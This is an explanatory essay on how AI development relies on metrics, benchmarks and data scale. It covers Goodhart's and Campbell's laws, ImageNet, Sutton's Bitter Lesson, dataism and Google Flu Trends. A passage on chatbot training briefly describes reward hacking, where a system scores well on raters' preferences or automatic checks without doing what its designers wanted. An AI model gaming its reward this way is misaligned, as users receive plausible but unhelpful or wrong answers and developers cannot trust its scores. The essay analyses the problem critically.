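# Metrics, data volume and progress in AI: the case for optimising what can be measured, and its critics

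## How AI development came to run on numbers

Developers build current artificial intelligence (AI) systems through optimisation, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a system to raise or lower a number. They use other numbers to decide whether a new version is better than the old one. Those numbers have improved fast, and the volume of data that goes into the systems has also grown. People disagree about whether such gains amount to progress. Economists and social scientists were already having a version of this dispute in the 1970s, about the money supply and crime statistics.

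AI development depends on numbers because of how machine learning works. In older software, a programmer writes the rules. Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a face or answering a letter politely, so in machine learning the programmer writes a score and has the computer search for rules that do well on it. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook definition, quoted in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020), requires such a score: a program learns if its performance on a class of tasks, according to some performance measure, improves with experience.

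A metric is a number that someone uses to judge how well something is going. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something one cares about but cannot measure directly. A target is a metric that people or machines earn a reward for raising. One number can be all three at once. A school's average exam mark is a metric when an inspector uses it to judge the school, a proxy because the inspector really cares about what the pupils know, and a target if the head teacher's pay depends on it. Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on a metric, and optimisation pressure is how intense that search is.

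Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise the use of proxies in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each state of the world *s* has a true value to the decision-maker, *G(s)*. The decision-maker does not know enough to act on *G* and so acts on a proxy *M(s)*, for instance by accepting only states where *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*. A higher *c* means stronger selection on the proxy. Much of the argument over metrics is about what happens to *G* as *c* rises.

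### One chatbot, four numbers

Suppose a company wants to build a helpful chatbot. No instrument measures helpfulness, so the company works with a series of numbers, each from a different stage of the work.

The chatbot starts as a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The number at this stage is the training loss:

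$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions, and *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token that came next in the training text. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, the token adds 0.69 to the sum, using natural logarithms, and if the probability was one in twenty, it adds 3.0. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss on a batch of text, shifts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next batch.

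The formula has no term for helpfulness or truth. Where a mistake is common on the web, a model that predicts the mistake gets a lower loss. Because the loss is averaged over tokens without regard to consequences, a wrong digit in a drug dose can raise it no more than a misplaced comma. After this stage, a model may respond to a question with four more questions, since its training data includes pages of questions.

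So the company trains the model further, this time on a reward. In one common method, raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to assign each answer a number *r* such that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer A is 88 per cent. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the raters with an automatic check of whether the final answer matches the key or the code passes its tests.

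The company wanted its chatbot to help users. It used raters' choices as a substitute for that goal, and it trains the chatbot on a model's estimate of those choices. A rater with a few minutes per comparison sees tone, length and confidence, but may well not check whether the court case in the answer exists. Nobody in the process sees what happened to the person who followed the advice. An automatic check is stricter, but it covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for. When a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, this is usually called reward hacking.

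Next, the company wants to know whether the new version is better than last year's, or than a competitor's. For that it uses benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions and the percentage the model gets right. People put optimisation pressure on this percentage when they try many mixtures of training data and many settings, keep what scores well, and publish the result, even though usually no algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise it. Real requests for help are vague, come with follow-ups and have no answer key, and a benchmark of this kind leaves out most of that. A plain percentage score also counts a confident wrong answer the same as a hesitant one, and a dangerous error the same as a silly one.

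Finally, the company releases the chatbot and judges it by product metrics: how many messages people send, how often they press the approval button, and what share of them return the following week. The standard procedure is to give the new version to a random group of users, leave everyone else on the old one, and compare the results. These metrics are closer to real use than any of the earlier numbers, but they don't show why people behave as they do. Someone who gets a full answer in one message and closes the window adds less to the message count than someone who has to ask five times. People may come back because the product helps them, out of habit, or because they have no alternative. Companies have sometimes said explicitly that they infer satisfaction from use. In 2012, as Thomas and Uminsky recount, Google wrote on its blog that more time spent watching YouTube signalled happier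 viewers.

The four numbers feed one another. Users' approval ratings can go back into the reward, and a disappointing benchmark score can change what goes into the training data. They differ a good deal in how hard anyone pushes on them, though. The loss is under pressure at every step from an algorithm that adjusts all the parameters at once, while a benchmark score may be under pressure only from a team choosing among a few dozen versions. That difference matters because, as Manheim and Garrabrant argue, the damage from optimising a proxy depends on the amount of power behind the optimisation. (They sort the ways a proxy can fail into four kinds, which involve noise, extreme values, mistaken causes and hostile agents.)

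### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Such trouble is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He describes its origin in an encyclopedia entry, which a central banking blog carries as *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they targeted the money supply, which can be defined narrowly or broadly. Each country tended to choose the definition that had until then shown the most stable relationship with incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, is supposed to have remarked, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

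Some breakdown in the relationships was to be expected, since 1973 and 1974 brought an oil shock, a property boom and bust, and wild swings in interest rates. But Goodhart noticed that the relationships seemed to fail worst for the versions of the money supply that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he proposed a law that a regular pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when somebody puts pressure on it in order to control something.

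Goodhart calls his law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The comparison behind it is also imperfect. A bank that picks the measure with the best record so far will sometimes pick one that was lucky, and such a measure tends to do worse later whether or not anybody applies pressure to it. Goodhart did later see a mechanism behind the law, which economists know as the Lucas critique. People change their behaviour when the way they are controlled changes, so past relationships are a poor guide to the new regime. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures by those they regulate.

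The American social scientist Donald T. Campbell reached a similar conclusion by a different route, and may well have done so first. His best-known statement of it is in a 1976 paper on evaluating social programmes, reprinted in a journal as Campbell (2011). The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted the corruption of the indicator and the distortion of the activity it measures as two separate laws.

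Campbell's police example shows both a corrupted statistic and a distorted process. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could improve it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic less accurate but had little other effect. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick also found burglars who got lighter sentences by confessing to long lists of unsolved burglaries, many of which he believed they had not committed. In those cases, the pressure to clear crimes had changed how the justice system itself worked. Campbell also noted that people in Chicago trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the census had almost no safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because jobs and money depended on the votes, while politicians had until recently made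 little use of the census. He acknowledged that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal".

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) contrasts Campbell, who saw participants exploiting a metric, with Goodhart, who saw an inference about a system break down once the rules changed. A chatbot's developers can face either problem. A team under pressure to top a ranking faces the one Campbell described. An algorithm that lowers a number has no career incentive, so its case looks more like Goodhart's.

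The sentence people usually quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. It grew out of a lecture she gave at Girton College, Cambridge, on the spread of auditing in British universities. She was adapting a line by Keith Hoskin, a historian of accountability, and her immediate subject was exams. The more everyone expects good exam results, the less the results distinguish one candidate from another.

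Strathern's version is the most memorable of the three and also the most absolute. Goodhart had written "tend to", and Campbell's law is a matter of degree, but Strathern's sentence has no such qualification, and people now apply it to far more than exams. It also suggests that a measure exists first and becomes a target later. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, rejected that sequence for measures of human performance, arguing that they had targets built into them from their beginnings some two centuries ago. The training loss fits his description well, because it was a target from the start. Yet engineers routinely compute the same quantity on text they kept out of training and learn a good deal about the model from it, so Strathern's sentence cannot hold without exception.

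### Informative, a good target, progress

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating three claims as one: that a metric is informative, that it is a good target, and that raising it is itself progress.

An American schools experiment described in Campbell's paper shows how a measure can be informative but a poor target. In Texarkana, private contractors provided extra teaching for children who had fallen behind, and were paid according to how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought test scores might well be valuable indicators under normal teaching aimed at general competence, but that once they became the goal of teaching, they lost that value and distorted the teaching. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was by definition a higher score on that test, so the rise in scores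 was itself progress.

Each claim needs different evidence. To show that a metric is informative, it is enough to find that it tracks the goal under the conditions in which both were observed. To show that it is a good target, one has to know what people or machines will do to raise it, and whether those actions also serve the goal. In Manheim's classroom example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that part of the grade will depend on the number of questions asked. The observation was sound, but the policy will probably fill the lesson with pointless questions. The claim about progress is a judgement of value as well as fact, because it requires that nothing important was lost in raising the number.

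A metric that has stopped being informative is not necessarily a bad target. If every student passes an exam because they have all learned the material, the exam no longer separates one student from another, but the teaching has worked. When all the leading models score 98 per cent on a benchmark, the score alone does not show whether the benchmark is like this exam or like the Texarkana tests.

The parties to the dispute over AI differ in how they respond to these claims. Defenders of measurement and scale hold that shared metrics are how the field finds out what works, and that optimising them with more data and computing power has produced real abilities. Dataism is the stronger view that data can settle most questions, or that the flow of data is valuable in itself. Statistical critics accept that proxies are informative at ordinary values but argue that they diverge from the goal when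 optimised hard. Sociological critics argue that people and institutions change once a number has consequences, so the number ends up describing a world it helped to make. Philosophical critics hold that some of what matters cannot be put on a single scale without loss, and that a metric can rise exactly as intended while people stop considering the value it stood for.

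## The case for measurement and scale

People who don't judge by a metric usually rely on expert opinion instead, and psychologists have compared the two since the 1950s. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as who would break parole or do well in a training course. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

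Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, found in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula didn't even need carefully calculated weights. Put each piece of information on a common scale *z<sub>i</sub>*, give it a sign *s<sub>i</sub>* (+1 or −1) according to whether it counts for or against the outcome, and add up:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i s_i z_i$$

Crude sums like this often predicted better than experienced judges who had the same information. Dawes thought people were good at knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, but bad at combining them consistently. In one of his examples, how often a couple made love minus how often they quarrelled predicted fairly well how happy they said they were. Someone still has to choose which facts to include, and a formula can't take account of anything left out. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts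 a man will go to the cinema this week as usual, because it doesn't include the fact that he has just broken his leg.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials and experts adopt strict rules of calculation mostly when outsiders don't trust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers made its cost-benefit analysis more rigid because rival agencies and other opponents kept challenging its plans. Outsiders can check whether calculations follow published rules more easily than they can dispute an engineer's judgement about a river. Similarly, a public score can let others check the claims of a researcher with no reputation or famous supervisor. However, Porter was explaining why people trust numbers, and a plan that follows the rules may still be bad.

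### The common task method

AI researchers got their own system of public scores from the American military. In the 1960s John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, attacked research on machine translation and speech recognition. He complained that speech researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." The linguist Mark Liberman blames Pierce's criticisms for a funding drought in both fields from about 1975 to 1986.

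Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), ended the drought by making evaluation the centre of the programme. Every team got the same recordings and transcripts to build with. A neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then tested all the systems and scored them by one rule. In speech recognition the usual rule is the word error rate:

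$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*N* is the number of words in the correct transcript, and *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words that the system got wrong, left out and added. A system that gets two words of a twenty-word sentence wrong, leaves one out and adds one has an error rate of 20 per cent. Translation was harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. In 2002 IBM researchers proposed a workable measure, BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a system's output shares with human translations.

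This arrangement of shared data, one score and open competition is called the common task method. Liberman recalls that many speech researchers disliked it at first, and one compared it to being back in first grade. But funders could use the score to see whether their money was producing results, and researchers could see within hours whether an idea had helped. People who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and groups with no DARPA money joined in.

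Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives a less cheerful account of this history. It describes a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark on which the most advanced AI could not beat "dumb" statistical methods, a result that helped bring on a long slump in AI funding. The two accounts may both be right. Regular testing benefited the people whose methods scored well, and they were mostly statisticians and engineers rather than people who wrote knowledge into systems by hand.

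### Why ImageNet settled an argument

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. The organisers supplied about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for an annual contest. A program got a test picture right if the correct label was among its five best guesses.

Most vision researchers at the time hand-designed the features a program would look for, such as the directions of edges in a patch of the image, and let the computer learn only how to combine them. A minority wanted a neural network, a model made of layers of simple adjustable units, to learn the features from the pixels. Sceptics had reason to doubt this approach, since neural networks had disappointed people before and little theory explained when they would work.

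In 2012 an eight-layer network from the University of Toronto got about 15 per cent of the test pictures wrong. The next best team got about 26 per cent wrong, roughly the same as the previous year's winner. Chance could not explain the gap. If a model has a true error rate *p* and the test has *n* independent pictures, the measured rate typically misses the true one by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

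With 100,000 test pictures, that comes to about a tenth of a percentage point. The sceptics had also entered the same contest and accepted its rules beforehand. They could still doubt the Toronto group's ideas about learning, but they had no comparable result of their own.

The contest compared only the methods entered in it. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician Donoho (2023) points to later work showing that a more mathematically coherent and much cheaper design could have made the same jump in 2012. Had someone entered it, he suggests, the money and talent might have gone to that design instead. ImageNet therefore gave good evidence that the neural network beat its rivals, but much weaker evidence that a whole field should pursue it.

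### Donoho and Hardt on why it worked

Donoho credits AI's recent progress to a way of working he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a task with a public score. When all three parts are in place, someone who hears of a result can quickly run it, change one thing, and publish a better score. He thinks each part is necessary. Entrants to the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, did not have to share their code during the contest, so rivals could see who was ahead but could not build on the leading method. Researchers who share data and code but have no common task lack a score that they all want to improve.

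Donoho's evidence is mainly that fields with all three parts have moved fast and other fields more slowly. That comparison is suggestive, but the fields differ in other ways too. A computer can score a transcript in seconds, while a cancer trial may take years to show who survived. One of Donoho's own examples also slightly weakens his case. A software package for analysing single cells spread through biology so fast that a colleague told him nobody would take his data seriously without it. Donoho concluded that the package won because it was easy to adopt and made attractive plots, almost regardless of anything else.

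Common tasks impose a discipline that many sciences lack. *Frictionless reproducibility* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes a colleague's remark that machine learning researchers have done more than social scientists to ensure their estimates of predictive performance are valid, for instance by testing on held-back data. Protein research shows what this can achieve. Since 1994 biologists have run a contest called CASP, in which teams predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The AI company DeepMind entered with a lot of computing power and won. Timo Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), call the resulting 2024 Nobel Prize the first for benchmark-driven research. The score closely matches the goal here because it compares a predicted shape with one that biologists have found by experiment.

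Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist in Tübingen, defends benchmarks while conceding nearly everything their critics say. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announcing his book on the subject, he lists the charges that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, draw on poorly paid labelling work and favour big companies, and writes, "All of this is true." He still calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers broke a basic rule of statistics in using them. The error formula above assumes that nobody used the test pictures to choose the model, so statisticians recommend locking them away. Machine learning researchers put their test sets online, and thousands of people tuned their models against them for years.

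Researchers used ImageNet to find better models for nearly a decade, although by the textbook its scores should soon have become worthless. The order in which it ranked models largely held on other datasets, even though the scores themselves did not. Hardt argues that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, since the field advanced mainly by climbing leaderboards. This is persuasive as history, but it doesn't show how fast the field would have moved under some other system, and Hardt himself attributes the success mostly to luck. By 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, he considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

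### More data and more computation

Shared scores let researchers find out which methods win, and the case for scale is that the winners tend to be methods that use more data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, a 2009 paper by the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued that people who work on language should stop trying to write elegant theories of it. Even an incomplete grammar of English ran to over 1,700 pages. Google had released counts of every sequence of up to five words in a trillion words of web text. The text was full of errors, but it was a million times larger than the carefully annotated collection that one of the three had used as a student, and they thought its size more than made up for the errors.

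"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) explains why speech recognition and translation had succeeded more than easier-looking tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. People transcribe and translate every day, so huge numbers of examples of the whole task already exist. Labelling parts of speech is not everyday work, so researchers must pay people to do it. Encoding knowledge by hand costs even more, and one project spent $10,000 a page on a chemistry textbook. The paper also describes a program that repaired photographs using matching patches from other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on and quite well with millions.

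Halevy and colleagues recommended memorising phrases and distrusted abstract representations that have no counterpart in ordinary words, but modern language models rely on such representations, which they learn for themselves. The broader advice, to choose a general method that can use plentiful unlabelled data, has held up much better.

A decade later, Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, extended the claim from data to computing power. Rich Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which pleases them and helps at first. Later it stops helping and even gets in the way, and the breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that applies more computation through search or learning. He attributes this pattern to the falling cost of computation. Adding human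 knowledge makes sense for a researcher with a two-year project and a fixed computer, but over a longer period more computing power becomes available.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Deep, massive search beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

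Sutton's four examples are less clear-cut than the lesson he draws from them. The chess machine also contained a good deal of knowledge from grandmasters, and Sutton grants that vision networks keep some built-in structure. Donoho objects that clever algorithms did much to make computers worth buying, and so helped pay for the cheap computation on which Sutton relies. All four examples also come from tasks with a clear score, such as the result of a chess game or the error rate of a transcript, so they are weak evidence about work in which people disagree over what a good result would be.

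### The argument as premises

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Experts' unaided judgement about which methods work is often unreliable.
2. A shared score on data held back from training separates better methods from worse ones more reliably than that judgement does.
3. Competition to raise such a score produces methods that also do better outside the test.
4. Over long periods, general methods that use more data and computation overtake designs built on human insight.
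5. Data and computation will remain available at a price worth paying.
6. Doing better at these tasks is valuable, and the pursuit of the score does not destroy anything more valuable.

Therefore developers should judge their work by shared scores and put most of their effort into general methods that scale.

The first five premises are empirical, and the sixth is partly a judgement of value. Meehl and Dawes support the first only by analogy, because they studied predictions about people rather than research ideas. The chess and speech researchers who backed the losing approach are also some evidence for it. The argument depends most on the third premise. A test can satisfy the second and fail the third, as the Texarkana school tests apparently did. ImageNet and CASP support the third for recognising pictures and predicting protein shapes, but a new task needs its own evidence.

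The fifth is a forecast, and Donoho rejected it in 2023. He called "brutal scaling" a speculative bet that had succeeded by amazing luck, and he argued that training costs could not rise another hundredfold or thousandfold. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's performance to its size and data, do show returns that shrink as models grow. But language models from the large closed laboratories have kept improving since he wrote, and Quanta Magazine describes new benchmarks as appearing and being beaten "with clockwork regularity". His forecast covered a decade, so it could still come true.

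### Scale as a means and scale as the goal

All of this supports the claim that scale has worked, but a person could accept that claim and still deny that scale is the same thing as progress. Suppose two teams build equally good translation systems, and one uses a hundredth of the data. Most people would say the team that used less data had achieved more, but it would have achieved less if scale were progress itself.

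None of the main defenders holds the stronger view in these works. Sutton comes closest in tone when he writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". But he is explaining what produces better systems, and his stated aim is agents "that can discover like we can". Halevy and colleagues valued data because it made translation and search work. Donoho attributes to the big laboratories the belief that scale is "the one and only path", but he quotes no one who says so, and anyone who believed it would still be treating scale as a means to something else.

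A related view about scores has some influence in the field. In slides for a talk, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) summarise what Hardt calls the iron rule of machine learning, that scientific progress is whatever works, "judged by benchmark results". The rule is compatible with everything above when it serves as a working rule for deciding which papers to take seriously. But if researchers treat it as the definition of progress, a higher score counts as progress whatever it cost and whether or not anyone is better off. Donoho complains that the field gives almost no credit for matching a result at a small fraction of the cost. Researchers can therefore come to reward scale without having chosen it as a goal.

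## Dataism: the view that more data is a good in itself

Rewarding scale out of habit is different from dataism, the belief that data is good in itself. Almost everyone who uses the word is describing somebody else. (The physicist Albert-László Barabási is an exception, but he adopted it in 2022 as the name of an art movement.)

### From a newspaper column to a religion

The New York Times columnist David Brooks popularised the word in a February 2013 column that called data-ism the rising philosophy of the day. He attributed to it the assumptions that people should measure everything they can, that data is a transparent lens which filters out emotion and ideology, and that data will help people do remarkable things such as foretell the future. Brooks said he was sceptical, but he credited data with exposing false intuitions. For instance, political scientists found after the 2004 American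 election that running 1,000 more commercials in a county than one's opponent brought an advantage of only 0.19 per cent of the vote. In *What You'll Do Next*, published that April, Brooks (2013) conceded that most advocates "understand data is a tool, not a worldview".

The complaint predates the word "dataism". Infostory's *Data-ism and Data Mania, 2013 and 1971* (2013) sets Brooks's column beside a 1971 attack on "data mania", aimed at people who seemed to measure a man by how much computer storage his file would fill. Steve Lohr, a technology reporter at Brooks's newspaper, used the word as a label for a technological revolution in his 2015 book *Data-ism*, about how large data sets were changing business and decision-making.

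The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the word a much broader meaning in *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016). In a passage that Porsche's engineering arm reprinted as *The Religion of Data*, he defines dataism as the view that the universe consists of data flows and that a thing's value depends on what it contributes to data processing. On this view, organisms are algorithms, and humanity is one large data-processing system in which individual people are the chips. The flow of information is the supreme value, so a good dataist connects to as many media as possible. Harari predicts that people who think this way will eventually let algorithms decide whom they marry and what career they follow.

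Harari described dataism and warned about it, though readers sometimes take him for an advocate. In *Planet of the apps*, Thornhill (2016) found the future in *Homo Deus* terrifying and noted that Harari meant his scenarios as possibilities rather than prophecies. In a public lecture at Cambridge, *The Rise of Data Religion*, Harari compared dataism to older faiths because it too promises happiness, peace and even eternal life, but on earth and through technology. He ends *Homo Deus* by asking whether organisms really are algorithms and whether intelligence is worth more than consciousness.

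Eight years later, in *Nexus* (2024), Harari attacked a more modest belief, which he calls the naive view of information. People who hold it think that enough information leads to truth, that truth leads to both power and wisdom, and that the cure for bad information is usually more information. Unlike the data religion, this view has identifiable adherents. Ronald Reagan predicted in 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control, and Barack Obama told an audience in Shanghai in 2009 that societies grow stronger as information flows more freely. In a comment printed in the opening pages of the paperback, Bill Gates counts himself among those who "saw more information as always a good thing" and says Harari is right.

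Harari grants that the naive view is often correct. Of the twelve children born to the poet Goethe's parents and to Goethe himself, three reached adulthood. By 2020, 95.6 per cent of children worldwide lived past their fifteenth birthday, which would have been impossible without collecting and sharing huge amounts of medical data. But he objects that most information isn't meant to represent reality. Astrology has guided emperors and brought couples together for thousands of years, and it has persisted even as people have learned more about the stars. He adds that political leaders have plenty of information about climate change and weapons of mass destruction and still fail to cooperate. These cases are good evidence that information doesn't bring wisdom by itself, though they don't show that the same leaders would behave better with less of it.

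### Can data replace theory?

Harari describes dataism as combining two claims, either of which could be true without the other. One is that people no longer need theories if they have enough data, and the other is that a thing's value depends on what it adds to data processing.

Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, defended the claim about knowledge in *The End of Theory* (2008). He argued that the scientific method of proposing a model and then testing it was becoming obsolete. Scientists, he wrote, learn that a correlation may be a coincidence, so they look for the mechanism behind it, but with petabytes of data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), "Correlation is enough." Google ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, without knowing why one page was better than another, and translated languages without understanding them. His main example from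 science was the biologist Craig Venter, who sequenced the DNA of whole ecosystems from seawater and air. Venter discovered thousands of new species of bacteria and other organisms while knowing almost nothing about how they looked or lived.

Anderson was partly right. A shop can predict who will buy an umbrella tomorrow without knowing why, as long as tomorrow resembles the days in its records. But it needs an explanation when it wants to change something. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding up the needle wouldn't prevent the storm, because the needle doesn't cause the weather.

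His examples also depend on more theory than he admitted. Venter could count an unfamiliar sequence as a new species only because biologists already had a theory of what DNA does and how species descend from one another. Google's ranking assumed that a link is a kind of recommendation. In *Arguing for data*, Blackwell (2013) used the example of Google to make a similar point against Brooks. He wrote that programs that gathered web pages already existed, and that clever analysis made the pages valuable.

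Physicists can't even store their data without deciding what matters. According to figures cited in *What Good is a Theory?* (Carroll, 2008), the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that was then about to start up, would create 10 petabytes of data a second and store about 15 petabytes a year, or a second and a half's worth. An automatic trigger therefore has to select which collisions to keep, and its designers need some idea of what an interesting collision would look like.

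Anderson wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", but one of Brooks's own examples is a good reason to doubt this. Brooks cited research by Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky, who concluded in 1985 that basketball players don't have hot streaks, because a player who has just scored several times is no likelier than usual to score again. In 2018 the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found a mistake in the reasoning. If someone flips a fair coin three times, works out what share of the flips straight after a head were also heads, and repeats this for many sets of three, the average share is 5/12 rather than 1/2. (Sets with no head in the first two flips are left out.) This happens because a run of heads puts several successes into one set, which still counts only once in the average. So players who do no better than usual after a streak of hits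 are beating chance. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the theory of what chance alone would produce, the same shots from the original research's shooting experiment showed a hot hand.

Anderson's best-known source was Peter Norvig, Google's research director, whom he quoted as saying that people could increasingly succeed without models. Norvig, who co-wrote "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", later denied having said this and said he disagreed with it.

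### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008, and it looked like a case where correlation was enough. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but typically about two weeks late. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 of the CDC's past figures, kept the terms that matched best, and used current searches for those terms to estimate current flu levels. They needed no theory of how flu spreads or why people search.

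In February 2013 *Nature* reported that Google Flu Trends was predicting more than double the CDC's figure. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the problems had started much earlier. The first version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Google revised it, but the new version overestimated flu levels by more than 50 per cent in the 2011–2012 season, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

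Lazer and colleagues compared Flu Trends with a simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports, adjusted for the time of year. The average error was 0.486 for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the projection. Even three-week-old CDC figures gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's search data did.

"The Parable of Google Flu" gave two main reasons for the errors of Google Flu Trends. One was "big data hubris", the assumption that big data can replace traditional data collection rather than add to it. Among 50 million search terms, some will match the flu figures by accident. Google's developers had already removed terms about high school basketball, which is popular in winter but has nothing to do with flu. Other winter terms probably stayed in, which would explain why the program missed a pandemic that arrived out of season.

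The 1,152 figures could not rule out coincidence because flu figures from neighbouring weeks and regions rise and fall together, so they contain much less evidence than the same number of independent figures. Independent figures would have ruled it out fairly well, since the best match among 50 million series of random noise would typically have a correlation of only about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With only 20 independent figures, the best accidental match would reach about 0.9.

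The other reason was that Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase searches about flu even when flu cases had not risen. Lazer and colleagues found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the program's errors. They could not prove the connection, because Google never published the 45 terms it used. But they argued that a media panic in the 2012–2013 season, the usual explanation, could not account for errors that lasted more than two years.

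Flu Trends is weaker evidence against Anderson than it first appears. The projection that beat it contained no theory of flu either, since it too was a pattern in past numbers. Its advantage was that the numbers came from a system that somebody had built to measure flu. The searches weren't worthless, either. Combining them with the CDC's reports brought the average error down to 0.232, a quarter lower than the reports achieved alone. In a reply to other researchers later that year, Lazer and colleagues stressed that the program's problems were not inherent to big data. What Flu Trends does count against is the idea that analysts can ignore where their data comes from. They need at least a theory of the instrument, even if they have none of the disease. (How far more text improves a language model is a separate question, which developers can test directly.)

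### Is data valuable for its own sake?

Philosophers say that something has instrumental value if it is good for what it leads to, as money is, and final value if it is good for its own sake, as many people think happiness or friendship is. The people Harari quotes in *Nexus* treat data as having instrumental value. Reagan wanted information to weaken dictatorships, and Obama thought that it made societies stronger. Dataism as *Homo Deus* describes it requires data to have final value.

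One test for final value, which goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, is to imagine a thing existing entirely alone. Imagine a universe containing only two banks of computers that send each other random numbers for ever. If data flow has final value, a faster cable would make that universe better, even though nobody would read the numbers. Most people will find this conclusion absurd. Their reaction doesn't prove it false, and a determined dataist could accept it, but the reaction shifts the burden of argument to the dataist.

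The mathematics of information doesn't help the dataist much. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, defined the average information per symbol from a source as

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the *i*th symbol and the result is in bits. *H* measures how unpredictable the source is, and so how much capacity an engineer needs to transmit its messages. It is highest when all symbols are equally likely. A random string of the 26 letters and the space therefore carries about 4.75 bits per character. English carries far less, because a reader can often guess the next letter, and Shannon later put it at roughly one bit. A page of 2,000 random characters thus contains about 9,500 bits and a page of a good textbook about 2,000, yet only the textbook teaches a reader anything. Shannon himself said that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering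 problem. Knowledge has to be about something and has to be true, and *H* measures neither.

A dataist could answer that data matters only when it contributes to processing, and that random strings contribute nothing useful. But the dataist then has to say what a useful contribution is useful for. If the answer is curing disease or predicting the weather, then health or safety has the final value and data is again a means to it. If the answer is more processing, the example of the two banks of computers is still a problem for the view.

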